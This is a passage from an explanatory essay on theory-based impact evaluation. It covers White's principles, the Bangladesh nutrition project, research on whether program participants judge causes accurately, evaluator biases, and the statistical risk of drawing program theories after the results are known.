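|---|---|
| Mothers bring their children to be weighed | Over 90% of children came at least sometimes |
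| Workers enroll the right children for feeding | Nearly 70% of eligible children were not in the feeding program |
| Enrolled children stay for three months | 26% did |
| Extra food adds to normal meals | 32% of women shared theirs, and many others ate no more than usual |
| Mothers of children in the feeding program receive advice | More than a third had received none |
| Mothers act on what they know | 94% knew they should avoid hard work in pregnancy, and 53% avoided it |
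| Weight gained in pregnancy prevents low birth weight | A mother's weight before pregnancy matters more |

One reason so many children did not get the food was that the local workers had trouble reading the growth charts. When the evaluators showed ten of these workers four invented charts, none of the ten recognized the one that showed a child growing normally.

The enrollment rules were also flawed because they admitted any child whose growth had slowed for long enough, and growth often slows in healthy children. In an earlier study, 37 percent of a group of well-off American children would have qualified for a similar program in India. In Save the Children's data from Bangladesh, more than 40 percent of the enrolled children were not malnourished.

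The project also aimed its advice too narrowly at mothers, who often did not make the decisions alone. Men do the shopping in rural Bangladesh, and a woman who lives with her husband's mother often has to defer to her. Only one in five women had sole responsibility for decisions about their own health and their children's, and only one in 10 did among those living with a mother-in-law. The World Bank's plan for the project mentioned mothers 35 times, but husbands and mothers-in-law only once each. *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation* (White, 2009) describes a focus group of women who told the investigators that they might follow the new advice once their mothers-in-law had died.

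The comparison group alone would have shown the World Bank that the project had done little on average, but not why. Theory-based evaluation found the broken links, which led directly to recommendations: invite husbands and mothers-in-law to the counseling, concentrate the food on the most malnourished, and train the workers properly. The early claims of success came from before-and-after monitoring data, which is much weaker evidence than Weiss or Mayne asked evaluators to collect. Anyone who had checked the links in 1998 would have had good reason to doubt those claims, because a feeding program that missed most of the eligible children is unlikely to have caused a fall of 61 percent.

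Yet reasons to doubt a large effect do not show how large the effect was. Chicago's schools also departed from their plan, and their students appear to have benefited. The World Bank needed a figure to decide whether the project was worth its cost. By its end, the project was spending about $333 for each child it brought up from being underweight. In a simulation, giving out the same money as rice cost $110 per child. The evaluators could not have made that comparison if they had found only that the project contributed to better nutrition.

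The evaluation had little influence at first. White reports that the Bank's nutrition staff continued to present the project as a success and extended the same model to the national program. That program was failing after three years and closed early.

### What White asks of an evaluation

By 2009, White was running the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation. He thought evaluators widely accepted the idea of program theory but seldom used it well, so he set out six principles for using it.

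| Principle | What the evaluator has to do |
|---|---|
| Map out the causal chain | State each step and assumption, starting from project documents and then consulting managers, earlier studies, field staff and the people the program is meant to help |
| Understand context | Learn how the social, political and economic setting could change the way the chain works |
| Anticipate heterogeneity | Decide before collecting data which groups may respond differently, and include enough people from each |
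| Evaluate impact with a credible counterfactual | Estimate what would have happened without the program, usually from a control group chosen in a way that avoids selection bias |
| Analyze the facts rigorously | Check whom the program reached, what they learned and whether they acted on it |
| Use mixed methods | Combine statistics with interviews, background reading and time in the field |

Context explains why a program can succeed in one place and fail in another. White describes an aid program in Ghana that helped raise enrollment and learning by repairing schools and supplying textbooks. The schools had been through years of crisis and had almost no supplies. The same textbooks might have made little difference in schools that already worked reasonably well.

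The third principle reduces the risk of mistaking chance results for real effects. An evaluator who tests 20 arbitrary groups at the usual 5 percent threshold should expect about one to show an effect by chance. A good theory narrows the choice of groups in advance. In a feeding program, for example, malnourished children should gain more weight than well-fed ones. The finding that the most malnourished Bangladeshi children benefited is therefore more believable than the same finding for children born on a Tuesday.

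White's best example of mixed methods is the mother-in-law problem, which he found by reading anthropologists. He then used the household survey's lists of family members to identify which women lived with their mothers-in-law. He tested statistically whether these women took part less often, and found that they did in the more conservative subdistricts.

Some parts of the causal chain can be established from facts alone, without a comparison. Evaluators of a farm advice scheme in Kenya found that it had not raised yields. The scheme was supposed to pass new research to its advisers, who would pass it to farmers. Evaluators didn't need a control group to discover that the research never reached the advisers, who were urging farmers to adopt methods that most had adopted long before.

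But White warns that some questions only look factual. Suppose a government gives schools a grant for each pupil, and the receipts show that one school spent it on textbooks. If the school would have bought them from its own budget anyway, the grant really paid for whatever the school bought with the money it saved. To find out what the grant added, the evaluator has to know what the school would have spent without it.

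The fourth principle matters most to the dispute. White says a credible counterfactual is "of course" a key component of a theory-based impact evaluation, and that finding one usually requires an experiment or a quasi-experiment. He also wants measurements from before the program where possible, and checks that the program has not spilled over to the control group and that no other program has reached that group. His paper therefore supports the weak claim for theory-based evaluation but not the strong one, because an evaluation without a counterfactual fails his test however well it maps the causal chain.

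White was even willing to give up the theory in some cases and keep the comparison. A World Bank study found that access to electricity reduced the number of children women had. The researchers could show that television probably played a part, by spreading knowledge of contraception, but there were too many other possible routes to separate. White thought an estimate of the overall effect was the best researchers could do in such a case. He also thought the average effect would usually be of most interest, partly because calculations of value for money depend on it.

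### Anti-theories and other replies to critics

White expected evaluators to ask whose theory they were testing. He had worked on an evaluation of social funds, which give money to communities for local projects such as schools. The managers believed the funds strengthened government, because officials learned from the funds' example and from helping to run them. Critics believed the funds weakened government by bypassing its normal procedures, hiring away its staff and disrupting ministries' plans. The evaluators tested both the official account and the critics' account, which White calls an "anti-theory".

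An anti-theory is a good protection against evaluators who look only for what the managers hope to find. It does not replace a counterfactual, because both the theory and the anti-theory describe what the program does. In Bangladesh, an anti-theory might have been that advice is useless to mothers who can't afford more food. Testing it would have helped explain the gap between knowledge and practice, but the main threat to the claims of success was that children were becoming better fed for reasons unrelated to the project.

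White also replied to the complaint, which Cook shares, that program theories are too linear. Critics can mean that the theory allows causes to run in only one direction, or that it treats each step as certain to follow from the last. White rejects both versions because evaluators are supposed to test the assumptions in the chain. One of those assumptions is that the program changed the outcome and not the reverse. For example, communities with strong social ties are more likely to apply for money meant to strengthen them. If these communities have stronger ties than others afterward, the difference may have existed before the program.

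That is selection bias, and an evaluator needs a well-chosen comparison group to deal with it. White's answer on linearity therefore relies on his fourth principle, and an evaluator who has only the program theory cannot use it. The answer also covers only part of Cook's complaint. A well-chosen comparison group can rule out the possibility that good readers were more likely to sign up for tutoring, but not that children attend more sessions once their reading improves.

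White accepted that program theories can be too static. Social funds, for instance, had trouble paying for the upkeep of what they built. Managers first assumed that ministries would cover it because ministry officials sat on the committee that approved the projects. When this failed, the funds tried general agreements with each ministry, then separate agreements for each project, local plans or maintenance funds. He wanted evaluators to update the theory when managers redesign a program and to record what the managers learned. If field staff depart from the plan, the evaluator should find out why and what difference it makes.

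White was less confident about the charge that evaluators who follow a chain will miss side effects, calling it "possibly valid". He recommended thinking through likely side effects in advance, including environmental harm, and visiting the field before choosing a design. Both would help, but evaluators could still miss an effect that nobody predicted and that appears late.

White himself suggested one possible side effect in Bangladesh. Women who learned about nutrition may at first have come into conflict with their husbands and mothers-in-law, so a benefit would appear only after some years. This could be true, but Cook complained about this kind of appeal to more time, and White gives no date by which the benefit should have appeared.

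### When there are too few units to compare

Three years later, White and Phillips accepted that some evaluators have to manage without a comparison group. They considered small-n methods the best available option when a program works with a single organization, when a policy covers a whole country, or when the cases differ so much that an average would mean nothing. They thought political obstacles or a lack of money could also justify these methods, but advised evaluators to try to raise more money first.

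White and Phillips did not extend this to every program that seems hard to randomize. If refusing people a service would be unethical, researchers can offer it to everyone, encourage a randomly chosen group to use it, and compare that group with the rest. This encouragement design can work even for some national policies, such as health insurance. White and Phillips also denied that a program's complexity is a reason to avoid a comparison. A comparison can show whether a complicated program worked even when nobody fully understands how.

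Their example of where a small-n study could help comes from Bangladesh. In one of the six subdistricts with data, counselors advised couples, and in the other five they advised only women. Comparing the six would not show whether including husbands helped, because the one subdistrict could have differed from the others in many other ways. Researchers could instead have examined whether couples' counseling helped women overcome the obstacles they faced at home. That would have been useful to know, because those obstacles often stopped women from following the advice, but it would not have shown how much better the children were fed as a result.

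White's later position is consistent with his earlier one if a credible counterfactual can be established without a control group, which his 2009 wording allows. He and Phillips wanted small-n evaluators to establish causes "beyond reasonable doubt" by testing detailed rival explanations. This amounts to the strong claim limited to cases where a statistical comparison isn't possible, so it would not cover a charity with forty pupils and a waiting list.

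In the blog post *Can we do small n impact evaluations?*, White noted that his organization still paid only for studies with a large experiment or quasi-experiment at their core. It had received more than 1,300 proposals for such studies, and over 200 outside reviewers largely agreed about what made a good one. But he doubted that ten evaluators judging proposals for small-n studies would agree on the best designs, or even on what a good design was.

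The small-n methods had a lot in common, but White could not find in them a clear standard for credible causal evidence. The usual advice was to use mixed methods, which he thought was almost uninformative. He looked for a better answer in psychologists' research on how people decide what caused an event, and came to think that people are not very good at it.

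## How far participants and evaluators can be trusted to judge cause

White's doubts matter because theory-based evaluations depend heavily on interviews. Test scores can show that Sam improved, but the claim that his tutor was the reason usually comes from his mother, his teacher or the tutor. If a program also had a randomized experiment, researchers can compare such judgments with the measured effect, but few have tried. When Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021) wrote *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, they had been looking for such studies for more than a decade and knew of only three besides their own, two of which their talks had inspired.

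### What trainees said and what the experiment found

Their most thorough test used an experiment on the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) program, the main American training scheme for disadvantaged people in the 1980s and 1990s. Staff at 16 sites randomly assigned 20,601 applicants to the program or a control group. About 18 months later, interviewers asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether the training or other assistance had helped them "get a job or perform better on the job".

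The figures below come from an early draft of *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2006). The later version (2020) has the same two main findings, that participants' answers were unrelated to the estimated effects but were related to cruder signs of success.

An experiment gives an average effect, not an effect for each person, so the economists used two methods to estimate who had gained more.

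The first relies on differences between groups. Because chance decided who got into the program, applicants who got in and applicants who didn't are also comparable within any group defined by facts recorded beforehand, such as people with a high-school diploma. The economists fitted an equation of this form:

earnings = a + b × T + c × X + d × (T × X)

T is 1 for people in the program group and 0 for people in the control group, and X stands for characteristics such as age, schooling and recent work. The program's estimated effect on someone with characteristics X is b + d × X. For example, X could be 1 for people with a diploma and 0 for everyone else. If b is $100 and d is $400, the estimated effect is $500 for people with a diploma and $100 for everyone else.

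The second method ranks the people in each group by earnings and assumes that they would hold the same rank with or without the program. The adult woman three-quarters of the way up the program group earned $938 more over 18 months than the woman at the same point in the control group, so $938 is the program's estimated effect on her earnings. Random assignment doesn't guarantee that this assumption holds, and it fails if the program moves some people ahead of others in the ranking.

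Even the simplest comparison gave little support to the participants' answers.

| Group | Said the program helped | Estimated effect on earnings over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Adult men | 63% | +$538 |
| Adult women | 65% | +$751 |
| Young men | 67% | −$777 |
| Young women | 72% | −$45 |

Only the gain for adult women is statistically significant, and four groups are too few to establish a pattern. The economists therefore repeated the first method for eight measures of earnings and employment in each of the four groups, with two lists of characteristics. Of the 64 results, seven were significant at the 10 percent level, about as many as chance would produce. People who said the program had helped had larger estimated effects in three of the seven and smaller ones in the other four.

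The second method gave one result that supported the participants' judgments. Among adult women, those at ranks with larger estimated effects were more likely to say the program had helped, with a correlation of 0.77. Among adult men there was almost no relation, and among young people the correlation was negative. People at the lowest ranks had earned nothing in the 18 months, yet more than half of them said the program had helped them get a job or do better at one.

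The answers did follow three other things:

- **The intensity of the service.** People who had received classroom training for an occupation or subsidized training on the job, generally the most expensive services, were more likely to say yes. Cheap help with job searches made less difference.
- **How well people were doing.** Adults with higher earnings were more positive. Having a job on leaving the program raised the chance of a yes by 8 percentage points among young men and 13 among adult women.
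- **Change since before the program.** People whose earnings had risen more were more likely to credit the program.

A rise in earnings after training is a poor guide to the program's effect, because people often apply after their earnings have dropped and would have regained some of those earnings anyway. Smith and colleagues suggest that participants act as "lay scientists". Working out what would have happened without the program is hard, so people use rules of thumb, such as that an expensive course must do some good or that a rise in pay shows the course worked.

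If participants judge cause by comparing before and after, interviews add less to a theory-based evaluation than they seem to. Suppose the evaluator already knows that pupils' scores rose after tutoring began. A mother who credits the tutor because her son's reading has improved since then is making the same comparison, so her opinion adds no independent evidence.

An evaluator could not have learned from the participants' answers whether the program had raised earnings. The trainees in the study may still have been right about their own lives, since they may have been thinking of benefits that the economists didn't measure, such as a more pleasant job or better prospects after the survey. The estimated effects are also imprecise, and the official reports on the experiment found few significant differences in effect between groups, so even perfectly accurate answers might not have matched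 the estimates.

### Better questions and kinder results

The other two experiments in the book involved different programs and questions, which Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2012) describe in slides for an earlier talk. The National Supported Work Demonstration gave jobs to people who had severe difficulty finding work, including former prisoners and former addicts. Interviewers asked participants whether the program had prepared them to get a regular job. Again, the answers had no consistent relation to the estimated effects.

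Jobs First, a Connecticut welfare reform, limited how long people could receive benefits and let them keep more of their earnings. Interviewers asked participants whether they agreed that, because of the time limit, they "went to work sooner" than they otherwise would have. Here the economists found a modest positive relation, particularly among older participants. They think the question's wording may explain this result, since it concerns one specific act and mentions what would have happened otherwise. But the program and its participants also differed from those in the other two experiments, and three experiments are too few to separate these explanations.

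Smith and colleagues proposed asking participants for numerical estimates, such as the percent chance that they would be employed today if they had not taken part. If 60 percent of participants have jobs and the average answer across all participants is 45 percent, the implied effect is 15 percentage points, which researchers can compare directly with the result of an experiment.

The economist David McKenzie tried questions of this kind on entrants to a business plan competition in Nigeria, where winners received about $50,000 each and chance decided some of the awards. McKenzie reports in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* that the grants raised the likelihood of a firm having ten or more workers by over 20 percentage points. For a separate paper, *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, McKenzie asked winners and losers whether they would be running a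 firm, and with how many employees and what sales, if their luck had been reversed.

Winners overestimated how much the grant had helped their firms survive and grow. Losers were roughly right about how much a grant would have helped them survive, perhaps because the true effect was so large that there was little room to exaggerate it, but they greatly overestimated how much they would have grown. Nor could their answers be used to identify which kinds of owner gained most. The owners made these errors even though they knew their firms well and had a precise question to answer. An evaluator who trusted the winners would have correctly concluded that the grants worked, but would have overstated the effect.

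People also have trouble with the simpler task of remembering how much their lives have changed. For *Can We Trust Shoestring Evaluations?*, Ravallion (2014) asked households in rural China at the end of a large anti-poverty program how their living standards had changed. Their answers were a weak and biased guide to the changes in consumption that surveys had recorded at the time. When he compared program areas with others, both kinds of data suggested no significant long-term effect on average. But he explained in a World Bank blog post that accurate memories were not the reason the two agreed.

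The most encouraging evidence concerns judgments about other people. In an experiment with cash grants in India, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (*Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, 2020) found that owners of very small businesses could help identify which of their neighbors would make the most of a grant. They were less truthful when their answers could affect who got the money. This is good evidence that local people know things about a program's likely effects that outsiders don't. It supports interviewing participants afterward less strongly, because the owners were predicting who would do well with money, not judging whether a grant had caused a success they had already seen.

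### How a useless program can pass its checks

In 1984 the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross published an experiment on a three-week study skills class. Smith and colleagues consider this experiment the closest parallel to their own work. The students all came from one large psychology course and wanted to take the class. Conway and Ross randomly assigned some to the class and put the others on a waiting list. All the students rated their own study skills before and after.

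The study skills class had no significant effect on grades, but students who took it reported more improvement than those on the waiting list and expected better grades. When asked to recall their first rating of their skills, they remembered it as lower than it had been, though they did not exaggerate how good their skills were afterward. Students on the waiting list showed no such bias in memory. Those who took the class seem to have assumed that it would improve their skills, and adjusted their memories to fit.

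A theory-based evaluator who interviewed only the students in the class would have heard that they attended, improved and expected to do better in the exam. Nobody would have lied, yet every link except the grades would have appeared to hold. An evaluator who had to report before the exam would have judged the class a success.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already believes, threatens theory-based evaluation. Evaluators use a program theory to decide what to look for, and the people they interview often know the theory too. White and Phillips describe several ways evaluators and interviewees can err. The table applies these to the tutoring scheme.

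| Bias | What might happen in the tutoring evaluation |
|---|---|
| Courtesy | Parents praise the tutors because the interviewer seems to come from the charity |
| Social acceptability | Teachers repeat the accepted view in town that the tutors rescued the school |
| Fundamental error of attribution | Parents credit a person, the tutor, and overlook an ordinary year of school |
| Self-serving bias | Tutors credit their methods when a child improves and blame the family when one does not |
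| Self-importance | The charity's staff date the school's recovery from the month they arrived |
| Contract renewal | The evaluator hopes that the charity will hire her again |
| Friendship | The evaluator has spent weeks with the staff and doesn't want to hurt them |
| Trust in similar people | The evaluator finds the charity's manager, a fellow graduate, more convincing than a doubtful parent |

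The evidence for courtesy bias includes a study of health clinics in Madagascar. Patients questioned as they left a clinic, by interviewers who seemed to be connected with it, reported more satisfaction with their treatment than people in the same areas did in household surveys. The two sources did not show this gap on more objective matters, such as whether the clinic had supplies. People leaving a clinic may also differ from those at home, but that would not easily explain why only the opinions diverged.

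In Ghana, researchers found that new cookstoves had not reduced people's exposure to harmful fumes, yet users reported better health. The training for the stoves had emphasized health, so White and Phillips think courtesy is the most likely reason, though it could have been a placebo effect. A comparison group does not solve this problem, because only people with a new stove have a reason to be polite about it. Experimenters who rely on self-reported outcomes can therefore make the same mistake as theory-based evaluators.

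In experiments that showed self-serving bias, teachers credited their own methods when pupils succeeded and blamed the pupils when they failed, although the teaching had no connection with the results. Institutions can do the same. White and Phillips accuse the World Bank of taking credit when economies improved after its loans for economic reform and, when economies did badly, blaming governments for not carrying out the reforms. The Bank also tended to date the start of reform from its own first loan, overlooking years of earlier work by the governments.

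Evaluators can give too much weight to whoever they happen to meet. In one experiment, people watched a video of a conversation between two speakers, with half seeing only one speaker and half seeing only the other. Most thought the speaker they could see had played the more important part. This is a concern for evaluators who spend most of their time with a program's staff and little with journalists, trade unions or village chiefs. White and Phillips present less evidence for friendship and contract-renewal bias, but both are easy to believe.

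These biases do the most harm where theory-based evaluation is already weakest, in establishing whether the program caused the outcome. Suppose the tutoring added nothing and the pupils' scores rose by 11 points anyway. The registers and test results would still fit the program theory. The evaluator would then ask the tutors, parents and teachers whether the sessions had caused the improvement, and most would say yes.

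How much that testimony shows depends on what people would say about a program that didn't work. Suppose a parent has an 80 percent chance of crediting the tutors if they helped and a 70 percent chance if they did not. An evaluator who starts out 50 percent confident that the tutors helped should move to 53 percent after hearing one parent credit them. If ten parents credit them and their judgments are independent, the evaluator can reach 79 percent. But if all ten are repeating the charity's newsletter, their answers count as no more than one parent's, and the evaluator should stay at 53 percent.

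White and Phillips conclude that asking participants directly what caused a change has "limited, if any, value". They still want evaluators to interview participants, who can supply facts about how the program worked. In Bangladesh, for example, women could reliably say who did the shopping and whose permission they needed, even if they could not have said how much the nutrition project had improved their children's weight.

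### Safeguards and the evidence for them

James Copestake of the University of Bath and his colleagues designed the Qualitative Impact Protocol to reduce courtesy bias. The interviewers do not know which organization or project the study is about, so they can't reveal it to the people they interview. They ask families what has changed in their lives over the past few years, in areas such as income, food and relationships, and what they think caused each change. An analyst who knows the program theory then reads the transcripts and records, for each causal claim, whether the speaker mentions the project, describes a cause that fits the theory without mentioning the project, or attributes the change to something else. Evaluators have used the protocol in at least 64 studies.

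A mother in Bangladesh who answered such open questions might well have brought up the price of rice, which a questionnaire about nutrition advice would have missed. And people are less likely to be mentioning a project out of politeness if the interviewer has never heard of it. But blinding the interviewer does not help the mother judge what would have happened without the project. She can still credit whatever came just before the improvement, or overlook a program that helped her indirectly, for example by training her child's teacher.

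The support for blinded interviewing is mostly indirect. The Madagascar study suggests that people's opinions depend on who seems to be asking, but it did not test the protocol. A direct test would be fairly cheap. The charity could randomly assign half the parents to an interviewer who says she works for the charity, and the other half to one who knows nothing about it. The difference between the two groups in how often they credit the tutors would measure the effect of courtesy, but not how accurate either group was.

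The safeguard with the best experimental support is to record people's views before the program starts. Conway and Ross could detect the false memories only because they had the original ratings. Smith and colleagues cite a 1976 experiment in which people recalled some of their earlier opinions more accurately when the researchers had a record of them and rewarded correct answers. An early record protects against mistaken memories of the starting point, but not against mistaken beliefs about why things changed.

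Besides a written data plan, White and Phillips recommend that researchers studying different places fill in the same template. They also recommend that evaluators record interviews, have more than one person take notes, and check important findings against different kinds of sources. They report no tests of whether any of these precautions make causal conclusions more accurate.

Having someone outside the team code the transcripts is sensible because it makes it harder to pick out only the favorable quotations. But if two coders agree, this shows only that they read the parents' statements the same way, and the parents could still be wrong. A coder also can't correct for a biased choice of interviewees or for a program theory revised to fit the answers.

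Searching for cases that contradict the theory has a stronger logical basis, because evaluators learn more from finding a break in the causal chain than from finding it complete. White and Phillips also recommend such a search, again without testing whether it works. For the tutoring scheme, this could mean interviewing families who dropped out, or asking teachers about pupils who came to every session and made no progress.

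## Program theories drawn up after the results

Evidence can contradict a program theory only if the evaluator has already written the theory down. If she interviews families who dropped out of a tutoring program before she draws the diagram of her theory, she can leave out any step that their accounts would contradict. She can do the same with test scores, attendance registers and any other evidence, and a reader who sees only the finished diagram cannot tell whether she drew it before or after seeing the evidence.

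### A chain that luck can draw

Suppose the charity tracks ten possible intermediate outcomes: fluency, spelling, vocabulary, library loans, reading at home, school attendance, homework, behavior, confidence, and parents' visits to the school. Suppose the tutoring does nothing, and each outcome has a 30 percent chance of improving over the year anyway, independently of the others.

In September, the staff commit to one chain. Tutors will build confidence, and confident pupils will miss fewer days of school, then hand in more homework, and finally borrow more books. The probability that all four improve by luck is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent.

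Now suppose that nobody writes anything down in September, and the evaluator waits until June to draw a chain through whatever improved. She needs any four of the ten. The binomial formula, C(10, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹⁰⁻ᵏ, gives the probability that exactly k of them improve. Subtracting the probabilities for none, one, two and three leaves the probability of at least four:

1 − (0.028 + 0.121 + 0.233 + 0.267) = 0.35

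Even if the program is useless, she will therefore find a complete chain about one year in three, more than 40 times as often as she will confirm the chain from September. If three links are enough for her, the probability rises to 62 percent.

The evaluator's June diagram might match the September one box for box, but only the September chain could have failed, because she built hers from the outcomes that improved. Suppose a reader starts out 50 percent confident that the tutoring works and thinks a working program would have a 90 percent chance of improving all four named outcomes. If all four improve, the September chain should raise that confidence to 99 percent. The June chain should raise it to 74 percent at most, even if a working program would always produce four improvements for the evaluator to link.

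The 35 percent figure assumes that she can make a believable story out of any four outcomes. There are 210 possible sets of four, and some would make very odd stories. If only ten sets made sense, at least one would be completed by chance no more than 8 percent of the time. But Cook found that he could have spelled out one school program's theory in several ways, and an evaluator who already knows the results has a good reason to look for more versions.

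The calculation also assumes that the outcomes improve independently, which is unrealistic for children in one town. The table adds two cases in which each outcome still has a 30 percent chance of improving overall. In the middle row, half of all years are good and half are bad. Each outcome has a 50 percent chance of improving in a good year and a 10 percent chance in a bad year.

| How the outcomes move | All four outcomes named in advance improve | At least four of the ten improve |
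|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.8% | 35% |
| Good years and bad years | 3% | 42% |
| All together | 30% | 30% |

When outcomes are correlated in this way, naming the chain before the results is less of a safeguard, because the four chosen outcomes tend to improve together. The chance of finding some chain after the results can rise or fall. If the correlation is perfect, the ten outcomes carry no more information than one, and it makes no difference whether evaluators drew the diagram before or after the results.

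For nine-year-olds, 30 percent is probably too low, since many of these things improve in an ordinary school year. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of improving, a chain named in September would come true 66 percent of the time without help from the tutors. Writing the theory first stops the evaluator from fitting it to the results, but it does not show what would have happened without the tutoring.

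### Late theories that are still worth testing

A theory written after the event can still be correct. Accident investigators start from the wreckage, as did the engineers who explained the Challenger disaster. But such a theory needs support from evidence other than the evidence that suggested it.

*Community health workers' involvement in mother–child care during the 1st year* describes an evaluation of a maternal health project in Burkina Faso. The evaluators first observed that more women were attending checkups after giving birth than before the project. They then wrote a program theory for the project's work in the community, tested its assumptions and looked for alternative explanations. The rise in checkups cannot count in favor of this theory, because the evaluators already knew about it when they wrote the theory. Evidence they gathered afterward about individual links in the theory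 could count, provided it could also have contradicted those links. Readers can make this distinction because the evaluators described the order in which they worked.

### What reviewers found in published evaluations

Many evaluators do not say whether they drew up their program theory before or after they had the results. *Using theory of change to design and evaluate public health interventions* (Breuer, Lee and colleagues, 2016) covers 62 papers published between 1999 and 2013, 44 of which set out their program theory in a diagram, a summary or a table.

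| What the papers reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrote the theory in advance | 27 of 62 |
| Wrote it retrospectively | 12 of 62 |
| Wrote it while replanning the program | 3 of 62 |
| Did not specify when they wrote it | 20 of 62 |
| Showed the sequence of change | 33 of 44 |
| Stated the assumptions behind it | 7 of 44 |
| Gave a timeline | 4 of 44 |
| Used tests of the assumptions to guide the evaluation | 2 of 62 |
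| Identified a breakdown in the theory | 4 of 62 |

The 12 retrospective theories were not necessarily fitted to the results, because an evaluator can write a theory late in a program without knowing them. For the 20 papers that give no date for the theory, readers cannot check whether it came before the results. Most of the papers that set out a theory showed the steps but not the assumptions those steps depended on. Timelines were also scarce, which supports Cook's complaint that staff can always ask for another year. Breuer and colleagues thought many evaluators had developed their theories superficially and used them cursorily, but did not count how many had examined rival explanations. Some evaluators may have done more than they had room to report, and only one person extracted the data from the papers.

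The four breakdowns are surprisingly few. *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) examined six published theory-based evaluations and found that none of the original theories was completely right. If program theories are usually wrong somewhere, evaluators who test them should often find a breakdown. Yet even if all four breakdowns came from the 49 papers that used a theory in an evaluation, that is only 8 percent. Six evaluations are too few to show how often theories normally fail, but the gap suggests that most of the public health evaluators either did not look very hard or did not report what they found.

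Earlier reviewers had similar complaints. Coryn, Noakes and colleagues (2011) compared 45 evaluations from 1990 to 2009 with the principles that the approach's leading writers recommend. According to Breuer and colleagues, Coryn's team concluded that evaluators had not used program theory in any meaningful way to frame their questions, plan their studies or interpret their results. Weiss inspected about thirty studies in the 1990s and found that many did not collect data on crucial parts of the theory. One program to reduce disorder in schools was supposedly based on ideas about organizational development, but the published evaluation did not examine that part of the program.

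Weiss also found evaluators who had followed their theories properly. One program relied on parents to help keep teenagers off drugs. Its evaluators found that parents were hard to recruit, and that those who came did not monitor their children's friendships because they did not believe the friends used drugs. A diagram drawn after the results could easily have left out the parents' disbelief. Ten years later, Rogers thought that evaluators were making more use of their theories, but that many simply asked of each box in the diagram, "Did this happen?"

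Contribution analysis is stricter in principle, because it requires the evaluator to account for other influences. In *The Use of Contribution Analysis in Evaluating Health Interventions*, Buetti, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2024) found seven published studies, six of which had developed their theories retrospectively. Four of the seven were empirical and collected evidence to test the theory. The other three reflected on the evaluators' experience of using the method.

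Two of the seven studies examined rival explanations with a structured tool, the Relevant Explanation Finder, which grades the evidence for each one. One of these teams had trouble distinguishing rival explanations from influences that had helped the program, although only rival explanations weaken the case that the program caused the result. Seven studies are very few, and Buetti and colleagues searched only academic journals, so they would have missed any analyses that appeared only in reports to funders.

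Evaluators could also draw more on existing research for their program theories. Lemire and three colleagues reviewed 131 published theory-based evaluations, and he summarizes their findings in a post for the American Evaluation Association's blog. In 60 percent of the evaluations, the evaluators made no explicit use of social science theory, and in 19 percent they did not specify where the program theory came from. An evaluator who takes a theory from earlier research has less freedom to change it to fit the results than one who invents a theory for the evaluation.

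Newer work gives little sign that this has changed. In their 2026 review of contribution analysis, Nielsen and Lemire repeat another evaluator's warning that some studies may be contribution analyses only in name. They also report that many of the realist evaluations in their 2025 study lacked an explicit strategy for analyzing the evidence. Without one, evaluators can decide what counts as support after they have read the interviews. Nielsen and Lemire propose quality standards under which evaluators would identify the most important alternative explanations and test them systematically, which would help with part of the problem. Evaluators would also refine the theory based on the analysis, but they would not have to date each version or test the refined theory on new evidence.

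### Revising a theory without fitting it

White wants evaluators to go back and forth between theory and data, and to change the theory when the data surprise them. He argues that sticking to a fixed model doesn't guarantee honesty, because researchers have ways of making data fit one. He distinguishes his approach, in which a good analyst lets patterns emerge, expected or not, from data mining, in which the analyst knows what he wants to find and digs until he finds it.

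White is right that evaluators need to revise their theories. If none of the six theories that Birckmayer and Weiss examined was completely right, a rule against revision would force evaluators to keep testing flawed theories. But his distinction depends on the analyst's motives, which don't change the probabilities. An evaluator who has no stake in the tutoring and looks through the ten outcomes with an open mind will still find at least four improvements 35 percent of the time. She may arrive at a better theory this way, but she still needs other evidence to test it.

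The charity could handle this by dating each version. Suppose that in the September version, the staff predict that practice will build fluency and that fluent children will then read more at home. By December, library loans have risen but fluency has not. The staff decide that the children are borrowing more because an adult takes an interest in them. They write and date a second version, and keep the first. In the new version, they predict that by the end of March, pupils who have had the same tutor all year will be borrowing at least one more book a month than pupils whose tutor has changed.

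The charity can test the new version against the loan records from January to March, but not against the December records, because the staff got the idea from those. If it threw away the September version and announced in June that loans had risen "as our theory predicted", it would be fitting the theory to the results.

By comparison, revising the theory honestly adds very little risk of confirming it by chance. Suppose the staff write three successive four-step chains and test each one only on data collected afterward. With the original figures, the probability that at least one chain passes by chance is about 2.4 percent. The charity would have to publish all three versions so that readers knew how many it had tried. Each prediction would also have to specify an outcome, an amount and a deadline, because a prediction as vague as "reading will improve" is almost impossible to disprove.

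If no new data will be collected, the evaluator can hold back some of the existing data. She might develop her theory from the records of twenty pupils while a colleague keeps the other twenty pupils' records sealed. If four outcomes improved in the first group purely through chance differences between pupils, the same four would all improve in the second group only 0.8 percent of the time.

This protects her against luck but not against a cause that affected all forty pupils. If the school hired an excellent librarian in October, loans will have risen in both groups. Records from another school or another year would be a better test. If she has only a few cases, she could set aside one type of evidence instead, for example by leaving the reading diaries unopened until she has written down what her theory predicts they will contain.

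Some evaluators only want to build a theory, which is fine if they say so. Malengreaux, Doumont and colleagues reviewed 17 realist evaluations of health promotion and separated those that set out to build an initial program theory from those that set out to test one. A funder should treat a theory-building study as a source of ideas to test, even if its diagram looks as finished as one from a study that tested its theory.

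### What a finished diagram can hide

Software companies are now building some of these safeguards into their tools. The working paper *Theory-based evaluation* (Causal Map, 2026) argues that evaluators should fix, date and name the theory before reading the evidence. Causal Map's software then uses a language model to find interview passages that bear on each link in the theory, and attaches the counts to the evaluator's diagram.

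The company wants the diagram to distinguish links that the interviews support, links that they contradict, and links that nobody addressed. A faint arrow could mean either of the last two. Parents who report that their children read less at home than before contradict the charity's theory, but if no interviewer asked about reading at home, the lack of reports is not evidence about the tutoring. Evaluators have usually gathered their documents before anyone writes the theory, so the company advises them to treat a link that the documents don't mention as unexamined.

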